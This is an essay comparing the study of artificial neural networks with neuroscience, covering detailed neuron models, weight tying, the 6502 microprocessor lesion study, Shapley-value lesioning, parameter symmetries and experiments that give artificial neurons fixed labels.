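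Computing power is less of an obstacle. The University of Electro-Communications (2025) announced a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Fugaku supercomputer. The simulation tracks the voltage in many compartments of each cell, according to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*. Nobody has measured the channels of ten million individual neurons, so a simulation of this size has to use values measured in other cells.

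The 4.2 million models also suggest something more hopeful. If so many combinations of channels produce the same behaviour, an explanation of the behaviour may not need the channels. Bast, Fruengel and colleagues (2024), in *Network-neuron interactions underlying sensory responses of layer 5 pyramidal tract neurons*, tested this on the response of these cells to the movement of a single whisker. They searched for the features of the input that best predicted when a detailed model would fire, and arrived at a formula of this form:

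P(spike) = f(Σ a(d)·b(t) − r)

The sum runs over the recently active synapses. The weight a(d) depends on a synapse's distance from the cell body, b(t) depends on how long ago the synapse was active, and inhibitory synapses count negatively. The penalty r applies if the cell has just fired, and f turns the result into a probability. Synapses more than half a millimetre away have almost no effect. Excitatory synapses have the most effect about 4 milliseconds after they are active, and inhibitory synapses after about 9 milliseconds.

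This is close to the formula for an artificial neuron, with a weighted sum, a correction and a fixed nonlinear function. It correctly predicted whether the first detailed model that the team reduced would fire within 25 milliseconds of the whisker's movement in 96.7% of trials. The average over seven models was 90.9%. The seven had five different shapes and different channel densities, but their fitted curves looked much alike. The responses varied mainly because of differences in the cells' inputs, and much less because of differences between the cells.

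An experiment on living rats supports this kind of explanation. According to Meulemeester and colleagues, the detailed models predicted that silencing certain layer 6 neurons in one patch of cortex would stop layer 5 cells from responding to the matching whisker but not change their responses to other whiskers. Researchers silenced that patch with a drug and got the predicted result, without needing to know the channel densities of any particular cell they recorded.

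The simple formula holds only when the rat is anaesthetised and an experimenter moves one whisker. It cannot reproduce bursts of spikes, which these cells produce more often in awake animals, and Bast and colleagues expect other conditions to need other formulas. An artificial neuron's formula, by contrast, is exact for every input. A researcher who moves on to a new behaviour never has to check whether the neurons now follow a different rule, and this may be the most useful thing about knowing the rule.

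### Uniformity and access in Olah's list

Artificial networks are easier to study than brains for several reasons, and only some of them have to do with the units. Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists six advantages, mainly with image-recognition networks in mind. If every neuron in an artificial network followed a different rule, and the network's file recorded all the rules, some of these advantages would remain. Those advantages come from access to the network. The second item on Olah's list combines having the weights with knowing how the neurons compute, so it takes up two rows here.

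| Advantage for someone studying an artificial network | Position of a neuroscientist | Comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Can record every neuron's response to any number of inputs | Records some of the cells, for a limited time and with noise | Access |
| Has every connection and its weight | May get the connections, but not their strengths | Access |
| Knows how every neuron computes its output | Has to measure or estimate it | Uniformity, unless a file records each rule |
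| Can study one neuron in place of thousands of exact copies | Has no exact copies | Uniformity (weight tying) |
| Can create the input that most excites a neuron | Can do so only through a stand-in model | Access |
| Can silence, activate or rewrite any part | Can silence or activate some cells | Access |
| Can study the same network as everyone else | Loses each animal, and each recorded cell, sooner or later | Access |

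Access to a network lets researchers create inputs that help show what a neuron detects. A neuron that responds to photographs of dogs might detect the whole head, only an ear, or something that tends to appear near dogs. To find out which, a researcher can start from random noise and repeatedly adjust the image to make the neuron respond more. If a complete dog's head emerges, the neuron is responding to the head, since everything in the image is there because it increased the response (apart from some effects of the settings that keep the image tidy). This method requires a way to calculate how each change to the image affects the neuron, but it doesn't require the neurons to be alike.

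Neuroscientists have tried the same thing by training an artificial network to predict a biological neuron's responses, then optimising images for the network. Olah points out that the resulting images may contain things that excite the network but not the neuron.

Researchers can edit a network without its units being uniform. Olah cites researchers who removed trees from generated images by silencing neurons, and others who stopped a game-playing program from detecting one kind of enemy while leaving its other skills intact. Another team replaced a large part of an image network with a version they wrote by hand. Researchers can also build on each other's findings because everyone can download the same copy of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from Google. Olah and his colleagues, for example, all know that neuron 447 in layer 4c detects cars.

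Most of the list therefore comes from access. Access can also make up for a lack of uniformity better than uniformity can make up for a lack of access. If an experimenter can record only some of the cells in a circuit, an unrecorded cell may drive two of the recorded ones and make them look connected when they aren't. Knowing that all three cells follow the same rule would not reveal the mistake.

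### Weight tying

Weight tying is the advantage that depends most clearly on uniformity. A convolutional layer that applies the same 64 sets of weights at each of 112 × 112 positions in an image contains 802,816 neurons but only 64 different kinds, so a researcher who understands one edge detector understands all 12,544 copies of it.

Olah estimates that weight tying often reduces the number of different neurons in early vision by 10,000 times or more. On a generous definition, the early vision of InceptionV1 has about 1,000 different neurons, few enough to study one by one. The human primary visual cortex has about 150 million. Without weight tying, InceptionV1's early vision would have roughly ten million, so most of the difference comes from weight tying, and the remaining factor of about 15 comes from the network's smaller size.

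Brains have no known way to copy synaptic strengths, but biology has a looser kind of repetition. Olah's *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* likens weight tying to the segmented bodies of animals such as worms, which repeat the same plan in each segment.

Language models share weights across tokens, so a long document produces thousands of copies of each neuron. Unlike the copies in image models, these save a researcher very little work compared with studying a brain. A brain needs separate cells to look at different parts of an image at the same moment, but it can use the same cells for one word after another. Sharing weights across tokens therefore gives a language model roughly what a brain already has.

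The number of different neurons that remain is also far larger than in early vision. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 96 layers of 49,152 MLP neurons each, or about 4.7 million different neurons. At one minute per neuron, a researcher working 40 hours a week would need nearly 38 years to look at them all. Even that would not be enough, because there can be many more features than neurons. When Anthropic broke down a layer of 512 neurons in a small model, it found more than 4,000 features.

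### If a brain offered the same access

Suppose neuroscientists could copy a human visual cortex into a computer, with every synaptic strength and channel density, and could record, silence or rewrite any cell in the copy. Most of the current differences between the two fields would disappear. The toy network's 500 unknowns could be read from a file, researchers everywhere could work on the same cortex, and they could optimise images on it directly instead of using a stand-in.

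Even if every cell in the cortex were an identical pyramidal neuron, the connections would still be harder to interpret than those between ReLU neurons, because the cells themselves are complex. In a ReLU neuron, a positive weight means that raising that input can never lower the output. In a pyramidal cell, the effect of a synapse depends on which of its neighbours were active and when, so its strength alone is less informative. Artificial networks can have a mild form of this problem. In the gated neurons of many current language models, raising one input can increase or decrease the output depending on the other inputs, even though all the neurons follow the same rule.

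Differences between cells would mainly make it harder for a researcher to generalise. Meulemeester and colleagues argue that even complete and perfectly accurate measurements would not solve this problem, because parameters fitted to one cell's dendrites generally don't work on another's, even within a type, and the same shape is unlikely to occur twice. Artificial networks have a similar problem, since two networks trained separately end up with different weights, but the formula for a neuron carries over between them without new measurements.

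Even if neuroscientists had full access to the cortex, it would have no weight tying, and the roughly 150 million neurons in V1 would all differ at least slightly. Researchers could group cells that seem to detect the same edge in different places, but they would have to check how well the cells in each group matched, whereas a convolutional network's design guarantees an exact match between its copied units. Researchers who study language models have no comparable shortcut. If neuroscientists had full access, these researchers would lose most of their lead and still have millions of different neurons to explain.

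## Does a machine built of identical parts become easy to understand?

If identical parts and unlimited access were enough to make a machine easy to understand, an old computer chip would be about the easiest case. Jonas and Kording used the standard methods of neuroscience to analyse the MOS 6502, the microprocessor that ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and (in a nearly identical version) the Atari games console. They treated three early video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

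The chip has 3,510 transistors, all of one physical type. A group called Visual6502 had removed the casing, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced every transistor and wire. This gave Jonas and Kording a complete connectome and a simulator accurate enough to run the games. The chip has no noise, and they could record or alter anything in the simulation. They expected all of this, along with the chip's small size, to make it easier to analyse than a brain.

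Saying that the chip has one type of transistor is a slight simplification. It has another 1,018 transistors of a second type, each of which holds a wire at high voltage until something pulls it down. These perform no logic on their own, and the analyses covered only the 3,510 transistors of the first type.

### How identical switches do different jobs

A transistor in this chip is a switch with three terminals. When the voltage on one terminal is high, current can flow between the other two. Two transistors placed one after the other between an output wire and ground form a NAND gate, whose output is low only when both are on. If they are placed side by side instead, they form a NOR gate, whose output is low when either is on.

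Engineers can build any logical function out of NAND gates alone, so knowing that a chip consists of one kind of gate barely narrows down what it computes. For example, nine NAND gates can add two binary digits and a carried digit, and eight of these adders in a chain can add two bytes. Other arrangements make registers, which hold small amounts of data while the chip uses them. The chip repeatedly reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, perhaps by sending the contents of two registers through the adder and storing the result.

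Electrical engineering students learn this description, and Jonas and Kording used it as the answer that a successful analysis should approach.

### What the methods of neuroscience found

A neuroscientist with a new connectome would probably begin by sorting its cells into types. *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (Jonas and Kording, 2015) describes a program that does this. It groups cells that tend to connect to the same other groups at the same distances, and it infers the number of groups from the data. On 950 neurons from a mouse retina, it broadly reproduced anatomists' divisions, though more coarsely than their full list of 71 types.

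They also ran it on the part of the 6502 that contains three of its registers. One resulting group contained transistors that store a digit in time with the chip's clock. Two others mostly contained inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, and another controlled the movement of data between the registers and a shared set of wires. The 2015 paper presents the groups as a success because computer architects would recognise them, while the 2017 paper calls the same result "superficially impressive" and nowhere near an understanding of the chip. Both judgements are fair, because the program found real roles, but the researchers needed the original schematics to know what they were. The transistors are all physically the same, and their roles come from their places in the wiring.

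Next, Jonas and Kording damaged each transistor in turn by forcing it permanently on, and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game. Damage to 1,565 transistors had no effect, and damage to 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors were essential to two games, and 186 to only one. If the transistors had been neurons, researchers might have named some of those 186 "Donkey Kong neurons". Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading", since the transistors belong to simple circuits such as adders and none is specialised for a game.

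The way the gates work may explain this result. If one switch in a NAND gate is stuck on, the gate gives the wrong output for only one of the four possible input pairs, the one in which that switch should be off and the other on. A game that never produces this pair while starting up, or never uses the resulting output, will start normally. A transistor that seems essential to one game may therefore be part of a circuit that all three games use, but only that game uses the gate's output for the affected pair.

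*Can a biologist fix a radio?* (Lazebnik, 2002), a satire on molecular biology, anticipated this kind of confusion. In it, biologists who know nothing about electronics remove parts from working radios, one at a time. One finds that the music depends on a long extendable object and names it the Most Important Component. Another finds that it depends on a graphite object instead, and the two camps argue until someone discovers a switch that determines which object a radio needs. An engineer would probably recognise the two objects as aerials for different wavebands.

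Recording from the chip was no more informative than damaging it. A few transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the pixel the console had just drawn, much as a neuron in the visual cortex may respond to a particular kind of edge. Jonas and Kording knew that none of the five such transistors they show had a direct role in setting the brightness. The link probably arose because brightness and transistor activity both vary between stages of the game.

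They then averaged the switching across patches of the chip, to imitate an electrode that records the combined activity of many nearby cells. The patches had their own rhythms, and the signal was weaker at higher frequencies, falling off roughly as it does in brains. Neuroscientists often take that pattern as a sign that a system is poised between order and disorder. In the chip, it is a side effect of the computation and indicates very little about where information goes.

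To find out which patches influence which, they used Granger causality, a method that compares two predictions of a signal Y. The first uses only the past of Y, and the second adds the past of another signal, X:

Y(t) = Σ aₖ·Y(t − k) + Σ bₖ·X(t − k)

X is said to "Granger-cause" Y if including X's past values improves the prediction of Y. Using the previous 20 time steps, the method correctly showed that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in Donkey Kong it wrongly showed communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

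The last method used all 3,510 transistors at once. It described the activity of each as a mixture of six shared patterns over time. Jonas and Kording chose the number six by hand because it gave the most interpretable results. They compared the patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two patterns matched the chip's clock, and another matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These signals are important, but someone without the list of 25 would have had to guess what the patterns represented. Even with the list, nothing in the patterns shows that the chip contains an adder.

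### Was the chip a fair test?

In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas describes the study's aim as exposing weaknesses in the methods. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reports that the study split a workshop audience at MIT, and that some of the enthusiasts told Jonas they had had the same idea ten years earlier.

A good reason not to apply the result directly to brains or neural networks is that the chip doesn't contain the rules of Donkey Kong. They are in a program in separate memory, and the chip carries out whatever instructions it reads there. Searching the transistors could therefore show how the chip adds, but never how Donkey Kong works. A trained network's weights contain what it has learned, so searching inside the network has a better chance of turning up something about the task.

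The essay *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, by a neuroscientist, traces this difference to how people build computers. Engineers separate the layers of a computer so that chip designers and game programmers can ignore each other's work. Training imposes no such separation, because it changes the weights in small steps according to how each change affects the whole network's performance. The essay suggests that this ties the inner parts more closely to the outside world. If so, the same tools would reveal more in brains and language models than in a chip. This is a conjecture, but it fits findings such as human neurons that respond to one particular celebrity and experiments that erase specific memories in animals.

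Lesions also seem to be more informative in people than in the 6502. According to *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026), the location of the damage alone predicts over 60% of the variation in the severity of stroke patients' lasting language problems. That is useful to doctors and shows that the regions matter, but it doesn't show what they compute.

The experiments on the chip were also weaker than they could have been. Starting a game uses many operations at once, so a failure to start could have many causes. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that lesions would have been much more meaningful if the processor had been repeating a single mathematical operation. They also call their use of the methods naive, and note that they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them.

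Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, suggests that a better procedure is to control a part's inputs and watch its output. A researcher who varied the voltages on a single transistor would soon learn how it works. Testing a handful of transistors this way would reveal the gates, and testing a larger group would reveal an adder. Together with the wiring diagram, these findings could add up to a description that would satisfy an engineer. But the groups are hard to choose. A hundred transistors taken at random would include pieces of several circuits, and Benster notes that nobody knows what the corresponding modules of a brain are, or whether it has a comparable hierarchy.

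Engineers understand the 6502, and much better than anyone understands a language model. The study therefore shows only that a particular set of analyses failed. Jonas and Kording claim no more than that, but they see little reason to expect the same analyses to do better on a brain.

### Trying the tools on neural networks

A neural network is more like a brain than a chip is, and it offers the same complete access that a chip does. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposed using such networks to test neuroscience methods systematically. Lindsay's scale runs from results that nobody can interpret, to results that offer some intuition but suggest no experiment, to results that suggest an experiment, and finally to results that the experiment confirms.

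For example, a method might separate a network's activity into patterns that reflect the handwritten digit in an image and patterns that reflect noise. If the separation is correct, removing the noise patterns should make the network better at recognising digits. Lindsay wants researchers to announce such tests in advance and publish the failures as well as the successes.

Lindsay prefers networks whose workings nobody knows, because researchers who already know the answer may steer a method towards it. But a method can pass Lindsay's test and still miss most of what a network does. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments that avoid this problem, because the researchers chose what the network would compute. They trained a small network to answer two yes-or-no questions about each input, an easy one that could be answered with a single weighted sum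 and a hard one that could not. The network learned to answer both perfectly, even on inputs it had never seen.

The easy answer accounted for over 50% of the variation in the activity of the last layer before the output, and the hard answer for only about 5%. Principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that vary most, therefore showed the easy answer clearly and almost nothing of the hard one, whereas an ideal method would give the two computations equal prominence. The gap arose partly because the network learned the easy answer first, and it narrowed when the researchers taught the network the hard one first.

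Representational similarity analysis, which compares two systems by checking whether they represent the same pairs of inputs similarly, was even more misleading. By this measure, a network that computed both answers looked very similar to one that computed only the easy answer and very different from one that computed only the hard answer. Two networks trained on the same hard question did not look especially similar.

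These problems affect interpretability research directly because it uses many of the same tools. Keller and Eisenmann note that representational similarity analysis came from neuroscience. They add that linear probes, which test whether a simple formula can extract information from a network's activity, are essentially the same as an established method for analysing brain scans.

Lesion experiments have also had mixed results. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, repeated the lesion experiment on a tiny network that plays Space Invaders, with 12 inputs and six possible actions. The network scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a person. The most damaging single lesion was to the connection from node 0 back to itself. Yet removing node 0 and all 11 of its connections, including that loop, did no harm.

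Node 0 stands for "do nothing". One of the inputs excites it, and the loop inhibits it. Without the loop, the input activates node 0, and the player stands still until the aliens shoot it. If both the input and the loop are missing, node 0 stays quiet and the game goes on as usual.

Fakhar and Hilgetag found this by removing many combinations of parts and calculating each part's Shapley value, a measure from game theory. It is the average change in score when the part joins the others, over all the orders in which they could join. Suppose, in round numbers, that the network scores 300 when intact, 300 without the input, 100 without the loop and 300 without either. Judged by single lesions, the loop would be worth 200 points and the input nothing. To get the Shapley values, we also count what each part adds when the other is missing. Adding the loop raises the score by 200 if the input is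 present and by nothing if it isn't, so the loop's value is 100. Adding the input lowers the score by 200 if the loop is missing and doesn't change it if the loop is present, so the input's value is −100. The negative value reveals the conflict that single lesions miss. The method takes a lot of computing time because the number of combinations doubles with every part, and Fakhar and Hilgetag had to sample them even for this network.

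Language models have far too many parts for that, so researchers must choose which to remove. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) borrowed a method from brain imaging for finding specialised regions. They gave 16 models stories that require working out what someone falsely believes, along with similar stories about misleading photographs, and picked out the units that were most active for the belief stories relative to the photograph stories. They did the same with hard and easy arithmetic. They then silenced the top 1% of units and tested the models.

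Silencing the selected units did no more damage than silencing random ones. On one mathematics test, silencing the least active units did significantly more damage. The units identified using arithmetic also mattered more for questions about beliefs than the units identified using belief stories. Part of the problem may be that Jamaa and colleagues used the outputs of whole transformer blocks, where no nonlinearity acts on each number separately. But an earlier study used the same approach to find units that language tasks do depend on. Jamaa and colleagues suspect that their sets of stories and sums were too narrow.

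In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) found that a unit's activity can be a poor guide to its importance in simpler networks as well. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) instead ranks components by estimated contribution, and reports that removing the highest-ranked components produces language problems like those of people with aphasia.

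Even when a lesion clearly changes behavior, it may not show what the missing part did. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts a finch's song, but finches recover after losing the region permanently. The sudden silencing had disrupted other circuits that could work without the region. A similar complication arises in language models, where later parts of the model partly compensate when researchers remove an attention head.

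Lesions are more useful when researchers design them to decide between specific explanations. In an experiment Hu and colleagues describe, mice had to remember a planned movement for a short time. Cells on both sides of the brain were active during the wait, and each side might have been working alone, backing up the other or depending on it. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the right pattern, but activity did not recover in time when they silenced both. So each side can maintain the plan by itself and restore it in the other, which describes how the circuit works as well as where it is.

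### What the identical transistors contributed

Jonas and Kording's study shows that uniform parts are not enough to make a machine easy to understand. The 6502 also had a complete wiring diagram, no noise and only a few thousand parts, yet the analyses failed to find its adders and registers. The study can't measure how much uniformity helps, because it did not compare the 6502 with a chip made of varied parts. The critics' remedies are better experiments, better concepts and a system whose insides reflect its task, none of which requires the transistors to be more alike.

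Having identical parts made the simulator easier to build, but a file with a separate rule for each part would have worked as well. In Fakhar and Hilgetag's network, the nodes do differ in how they combine their inputs and in the function they apply to the result. Single lesions misled the researchers there as they had in the chip, in both cases because of how the parts were connected.

Uniformity isn't necessary for understanding a machine either. Lazebnik's radio has about a hundred parts, including resistors, capacitors and transistors, and a trained repairman could fix it. Lazebnik attributes this to the language that engineers share. A circuit diagram gives every part a standard symbol and the values that affect its behaviour, and an engineer can pick out an amplifier in the diagram of an unfamiliar device because the pattern is familiar.

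## Can differences between units make a network easier to understand?

A repairman who opens an unfamiliar radio can tell a capacitor from a transistor by looking, which narrows down what each part might do. The transistors in the 6502 microprocessor are identical, so looking at them gives no such clue. Whittington and Dorrell make the most developed argument that brains do give such clues. They argue that a handful of biological details break the network's symmetries, which are changes to its parts that leave its output the same.

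### What can change without changing the output

A network with one hidden layer computes

y = W₂ f(W₁x + b)

Each row of W₁ holds one unit's incoming weights, b holds the biases, f is the nonlinear function, and each column of W₂ holds one unit's outgoing weights. Reordering the units never changes y. If a matrix P puts them in a new order, the reordered network computes

W₂Pᵀ f(PW₁x + Pb) = W₂PᵀP f(W₁x + b) = W₂ f(W₁x + b)

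Since f treats every unit alike, applying it before or after the reordering gives the same result, and Pᵀ then undoes P.

Rescaling a unit also leaves y the same if f is ReLU. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number multiplies its output by that number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number cancels the effect. For example, a unit with weights 1 and −2 and a bias of 0.5 turns inputs of 3 and 1 into 1.5. With weights 2 and −4 and a bias of 1, it gives 3, but halving its outgoing weights keeps its effect on later units the same. The gated neurons in many current language models can be rescaled in a similar way, because they multiply two weighted sums together and only one of them goes through a nonlinear function first.

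If f is linear, so that it returns its input unchanged, even a rotation that mixes the units together has no effect on y. For a rotation R,

W₂Rᵀ(RW₁x + Rb) = W₂(W₁x + b)

ReLU prevents this because rotating the sums before ReLU and rotating back afterward can change the result. Suppose two units have sums of 1 and −1, which ReLU turns into 1 and 0. Rotating the sums by 45 degrees first gives about 1.41 and 0, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back then gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0.

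If a network can be rotated freely, there is no reason to expect any one unit to represent a single thing, because countless mixtures of the units work equally well. If the units can only be reordered, each may have a clear function, but nothing determines in advance which unit will have which function.

Six interchangeable units have 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 possible orders. If three are of one type and three of another, and a unit can swap only with others of its type, there are (3 × 2 × 1) × (3 × 2 × 1) = 36 possible orders. If every unit is its own type, there is only one. The number of possible orders grows very quickly with the number of interchangeable units. For one of GPT-3's layers of 49,152 neurons, it has about 209,000 digits.

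Whittington and Dorrell match each symmetry with biological details that break it:

| Symmetry | What it leaves open | What breaks it in a brain | Do neurons have to differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | How strongly a unit responds | The energy cost of spikes and strong synapses | No |
| Rotation | Whether a unit has a single job | Firing rates can't be negative, and most energy costs also favour some directions | No |
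| Reordering | Which unit has which job | The cost of long wires, and cell types | Yes, in position or type |

A penalty on energy use breaks the rescaling symmetry because it is lowest at one scale. If the penalty is the sum of the squared weights, it is 17 for a unit with an incoming weight of 4 and an outgoing weight of 1. Changing both weights to 2 reduces the penalty to 8 without changing the unit's effect on the output.

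### Two neurons and two variables

Whittington and Dorrell illustrate the effect of these constraints with two neurons that represent two unrelated variables, s and t. Each variable takes values between −1 and 1, and every combination is equally likely. Each neuron could represent one variable, or both neurons could represent mixtures of the two, such as (s + t)/√2 and (s − t)/√2. The mixtures carry the same information as s and t and have the same variance.

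But a neuron can't fire at a negative rate, so each needs a baseline high enough to keep its rate at or above zero. The lowest value of s is −1, which requires a baseline of 1. The lowest value of (s + t)/√2 is −√2, which requires a baseline of about 1.41. If energy use is the average of the squared firing rate, a neuron for a single variable uses 1/3 for the variation plus 1 for the baseline, and a mixed neuron uses 1/3 plus 2. Two single-variable neurons therefore use 8/3 and two mixed neurons use 14/3, so mixing the variables takes 75% more energy. If rates could be negative, neither pair would need a baseline and both would use 2/3.

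The result depends on which combinations of s and t occur. The mixed neurons need a higher baseline because s and t sometimes reach their extremes together, at the corners of a square. If the combinations filled a circle instead, every neuron would need the same baseline, and mixing would carry no extra penalty. Whittington and Dorrell use this dependence on "square-ness" to explain why grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves around, sometimes shift their pattern towards rewards.

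The same kind of cost can affect which method a network learns. In an example that Whittington and Dorrell take from other researchers, a network sees two numbers, each 1 or −1, and must answer 1 if they match and −1 if they don't. It also sees a third number, which is the correct answer multiplied by a constant Δ. One solution reads only the third number and needs two ReLU neurons, one for positive values and one for negative values. Another gives each of the four possible inputs its own neuron. If the cost is the sum of the squared weights, the cheapest version of each solution costs:

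two neurons: 4/Δ

four neurons: 8/√(2 + Δ²)

When Δ is 0.5, the two-neuron solution has a cost of 8 and the four-neuron solution about 5.3. When Δ is 1, the costs are 4 and about 4.6. The two-neuron solution has the lower cost once Δ exceeds √(2/3), or about 0.82. A researcher could tell which solution a network had learned by recording from single neurons, since each neuron would respond to two of the inputs in one solution and only one in the other.

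These examples are good evidence that constraints can make single neurons informative, but not that differences between neurons can, because all the neurons in them are identical and face the same constraints. In the two-variable case, nothing determines which neuron will represent s. An artificial network can have the same constraints without any cell types, because ReLU rules out negative outputs and engineers often penalise large weights during training. Whittington and Dorrell note that the details they consider most important also make artificial networks easier to interpret.

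### Cell types as labels

Differences between units matter for the remaining symmetry, reordering. If each type of neuron suits a particular job, a researcher who knows a cell's type has a clue to its job before recording from it.

Whittington and Dorrell's examples include the neurons that release dopamine, which helped researchers recognise that the brain uses a method called temporal difference learning. The learner keeps a running prediction V of future reward and corrects it using the error

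δ = r + V(next) − V(now)

where r is the reward just received. (Most versions also discount later rewards slightly.) Suppose an animal has learned that a tone always precedes a drink worth 1. The tone comes as a surprise and raises the prediction from 0 to 1, so δ is 1. The drink itself then gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the drink fails to arrive, δ is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. Dopamine neurons behave much like this, with a burst of spikes at the tone, little change at the expected drink and a pause if it doesn't come. They are a tiny fraction of the brain's neurons, but they lie in much the same places in every animal and share a recognisable chemistry. Researchers can therefore pool recordings from many cells and animals, which would be much harder if they had to find those cells by their responses alone.

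Labels are even more useful when cells with different jobs lie side by side. The striatum, a region involved in choosing actions, contains two main groups of output neurons that look alike and are mixed together. One group has mostly D1 dopamine receptors and belongs to a pathway that promotes actions, while the other has mostly D2 receptors and belongs to a pathway that suppresses them. Stimulating the area with an electrode would activate both pathways at once. With a technique called optogenetics, researchers can instead use the genes that distinguish the two groups to make only the D1 cells produce a light-sensitive protein, then switch those cells on with light.

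Labels also let researchers find the same neuron in another animal, as the fly researchers did when they matched nearly all the neurons in two brains. Artificial networks trained separately have no equivalent. If Google had trained InceptionV1 again from a different random start, the car detector, now neuron 447, could have had any number in its layer.

A neuron's position can also indicate what it does. Long axons use space and energy, so neurons that work together tend to lie close together. Whittington and Dorrell cite artificial networks that developed realistic maps of the visual cortex when researchers added a penalty for long connections. In those networks, a unit's position gives some indication of what it does, even though all the units follow the same rule.

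### What the labels don't explain

A network's file gives every neuron a fixed number, so a researcher who has the network can always tell which neuron a finding is about, even though the neurons could be put in 720 different orders. Reordering becomes a problem only when researchers want to apply a finding to another network, including the next version of the same model. Even then, they can try to match neurons by their weights or responses.

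Labels are also coarse. A cell's D1 receptors suggest that it promotes an action, but they don't show which action, when it does so, or how its inputs determine this. A striatum has many D1 cells, and the label doesn't distinguish between them.

Genetic types may not cause some of the order that seems to come from them. Whittington and Dorrell suggest that some functional modules that look genetically determined might emerge anyway, because firing rates can't be negative and firing uses energy. Many of the neurons they cite to defend single-cell recording count as types only because they respond similarly. Examples are grid cells and a group of prefrontal neurons that track an animal's progress through a task.

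They also doubt that most biological detail affects which algorithm the brain uses. They guess that ion channels, dendrites and gene expression usually matter little, and suggest that neurotransmitters and cortical layers affect how the brain carries out an algorithm but not which one it uses. They call their thesis "a long way from substantiated", partly because testing it requires knowing what a brain area computes, and in vision, researchers often don't know that. Overall, their paper supports shared constraints more strongly than differences between neurons.

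### Giving artificial neurons labels

Researchers can test the effect of labels by building networks whose neurons are not interchangeable. Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, did this in two ways. In one, they fixed some of each neuron's incoming weights before training, choosing a different set of inputs for each neuron. The fixed weights had random values much larger than typical trained weights. All the neurons still followed the same formula, but each had its own set of fixed connections.

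In the other version, they changed the formula by multiplying each neuron's weighted sum by a number between 0 and 1. That number depended on a fixed random mixture of all the sums in the layer. The mixture was different for every neuron, so these units did not strictly follow one rule.

To test whether the labels worked, Lim and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random starts and averaged each pair's weights. The average should still work if neuron 12 has a similar function in both networks, but if it detects edges in one and fur in the other, its averaged weights will probably detect neither. They measured how much higher the averaged network's error was than the mean error of the two originals, so a result near zero means that averaging did little or no harm. For comparison, they also averaged pairs of ordinary networks after using a program called Git Re-Basin to reorder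 one network's neurons to match the other's.

| Network | Ordinary | Ordinary, after matching | Different formulas | Different fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 3.29 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 0.93 |
| Image classifier, eight times as wide | 2.64 | 0.51 | 1.49 | 0.03 |
| Classifier of scientific papers | 1.48 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Fixed weights identified neurons very well in the wider image network, where averaging did almost no harm. Giving neurons different formulas helped less than fixing weights, and also less than matching ordinary networks after training. In these experiments, a neuron's fixed weights did more to determine its role than its formula did.

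Lim and colleagues also tested whether the labels made weights easier for another program to read. They trained networks to predict an image classifier's accuracy from its weights alone. A simple network that read the weights as a plain list explained 33% of the variation in accuracy among ordinary classifiers and 59% among those with fixed weights. A method designed to ignore the order of the neurons explained about 98% in both cases. So the labels helped the network that was sensitive to order, but made almost no difference to the more accurate method. Predicting accuracy is also much easier than explaining how a classifier works, and Lim and colleagues say they did not explore interpretability extensively.

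Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, worked out when such labels should hold from one training run to the next. They found that neurons with different wiring can still be interchangeable in practice. In a simplified version of one of their examples, two signals each reach the layer through a strong input and a copy a tenth as strong. Neuron A can use the strong input for the first signal and the weak copy of the second, and neuron B has the reverse. Either neuron can read either signal, but neuron A needs a weight ten times as large as neuron B's to read the second. Training tends to favour small weights, so neuron A will probably end up with the first signal every time. If the copies were as strong as the originals, the neurons could swap signals without needing larger weights, and the difference in their wiring would not label them.

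Real data is full of such copies. For example, a neuron that can't see one pixel can often infer its brightness from the neighbouring pixels. Large fixed weights create stronger labels, provided that the data varies in enough independent ways. Bürgin and colleagues show that the smallest gap between the fixed parts of any two neurons scales as

√k · m^(−2/k)

where m is the number of neurons and k is the number of independent directions in which the data varies. With 1,000 neurons, the factor m^(−2/k) is one millionth if k is 1 but about 0.87 if k is 100. In simple data, many neurons are therefore almost interchangeable whatever their fixed weights.

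Strong labels also limit how much a neuron can learn, because its fixed weights dominate. Bürgin and colleagues prove that a two-layer network of such neurons cannot approximate some functions well. Brains may face a similar trade-off between giving neurons fixed roles and letting them learn new ones, although the proof covers only artificial networks.

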